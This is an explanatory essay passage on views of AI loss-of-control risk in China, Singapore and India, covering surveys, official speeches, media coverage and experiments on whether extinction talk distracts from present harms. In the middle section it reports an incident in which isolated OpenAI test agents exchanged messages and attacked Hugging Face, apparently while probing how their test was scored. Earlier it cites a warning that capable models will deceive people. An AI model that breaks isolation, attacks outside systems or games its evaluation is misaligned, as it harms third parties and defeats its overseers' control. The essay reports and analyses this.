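People who expect powerful AI only in the distant future have less reason to fear it now. Yi Zeng's research centre in Beijing surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. According to Corvino and Li's summary, about 76% thought people could achieve it, but most didn't expect it before 2050. Corvino and Li also report that around 90% expected it only after 2120, which is hard to reconcile with 2050 as the majority's earliest date. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier, and AI has progressed so quickly since that the answers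 could be quite different today.

Yi Zeng has warned of human extinction for years, telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause it in both the short and the long term. Andrew Yao, another leading Chinese computer scientist, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both help lead China's AI safety institute, founded that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose president considers human extinction the most likely result of advanced AI, collected these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI chose statements that show a willingness to cooperate. The collection shows that prominent Chinese scientists hold these views, but it doesn't measure how many others do.

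China's president, Xi Jinping, also expressed concern when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the passages of his speech quoted by MIRI, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The speech's official English text comes from Xinhua, the state news agency. Similar official warnings go back at least to 2023, when China's UN ambassador compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse. Elsewhere in Asia, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also from July, includes assessing the risk of loss of control among its priorities.

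Such statements are hard to reconcile with the belief that only Westerners fear losing control of AI. They may also make the subject safer to discuss in China, where posts about catastrophe are scarce. But a government and its citizens can mean different things by control. An AI that always obeys officials is under human control, yet ordinary people could have no influence over what it does. That would be much like the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

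### Did the events of 2026 change discussion outside the West?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

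The incident was much closer to the expert idea of a misdirected goal than to a film about hostile robots. It didn't meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale of severity that fits it better, from a small deviation through "bounded" loss of control, which is serious but possible to end, to the strict kind, which is serious and lasting. The attack probably belongs at the lower end. The safety report judged AI incapable of the sustained independent action that loss of control would require, but it came out five months before the attack, so that judgement is dated.

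In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

In India, NDTV covered Coxon's resignation and the agents' attack, and gave the MIT threshold as "10 lakh" (one million) deaths. Hindustan Times ran its explainer on how AI might kill everyone. But most of the experts they quote work in North America, and both opinion surveys NDTV cites are American. The coverage shows that Indian editors thought readers would be interested, but it doesn't show whether those readers became more afraid.

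The large international surveys can't show whether people became more afraid after the attack, because Ipsos and Pew finished their interviews before it. Russian Field asked about AI escaping human control in November, after the attack, but no earlier poll had included the same question.

Xi's warning wasn't a response to the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack one day before his speech, but OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until three days after the speech. Chinese officials had been giving similar warnings for years, so the incident probably confirmed an existing concern.

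Much of the online discussion that journalists reported from Asia that autumn was still about work, including the job cuts at Laoganma and Qualcomm. Journalists may have missed a growing debate about catastrophe, particularly on platforms that few foreigners read. But there is little evidence so far that the attack or the calls for a slower pace made ordinary people outside the West talk more about losing control of AI.

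### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination. The argument could also apply to the Kenyan data labellers who complained about their pay and working conditions, since news stories about extinction may leave less space for those complaints.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

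In an experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more overall. Worry about one danger therefore doesn't seem to reduce worry about another, at least over the short time the experiment covered.

The results may not hold outside these two Western countries. If Chinese state media concentrated on a distant catastrophe while censors removed complaints about surveillance, people would see less about present harms, even if they were able to worry about both. The closest Chinese evidence is Corvino and Li's survey of students, whose two most common first choices among AI risks were surveillance and existential risk. Concern about one evidently didn't keep the other off the students' list, but the survey didn't test what happens when people read more about catastrophe.

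The experiments also measured individual concern, whereas many critics worry about how governments and the media spend their limited time and money. If a parliament holds only one hearing on AI and devotes it to extinction, it won't hear from data labellers, even if every member cares about how much labellers are paid.
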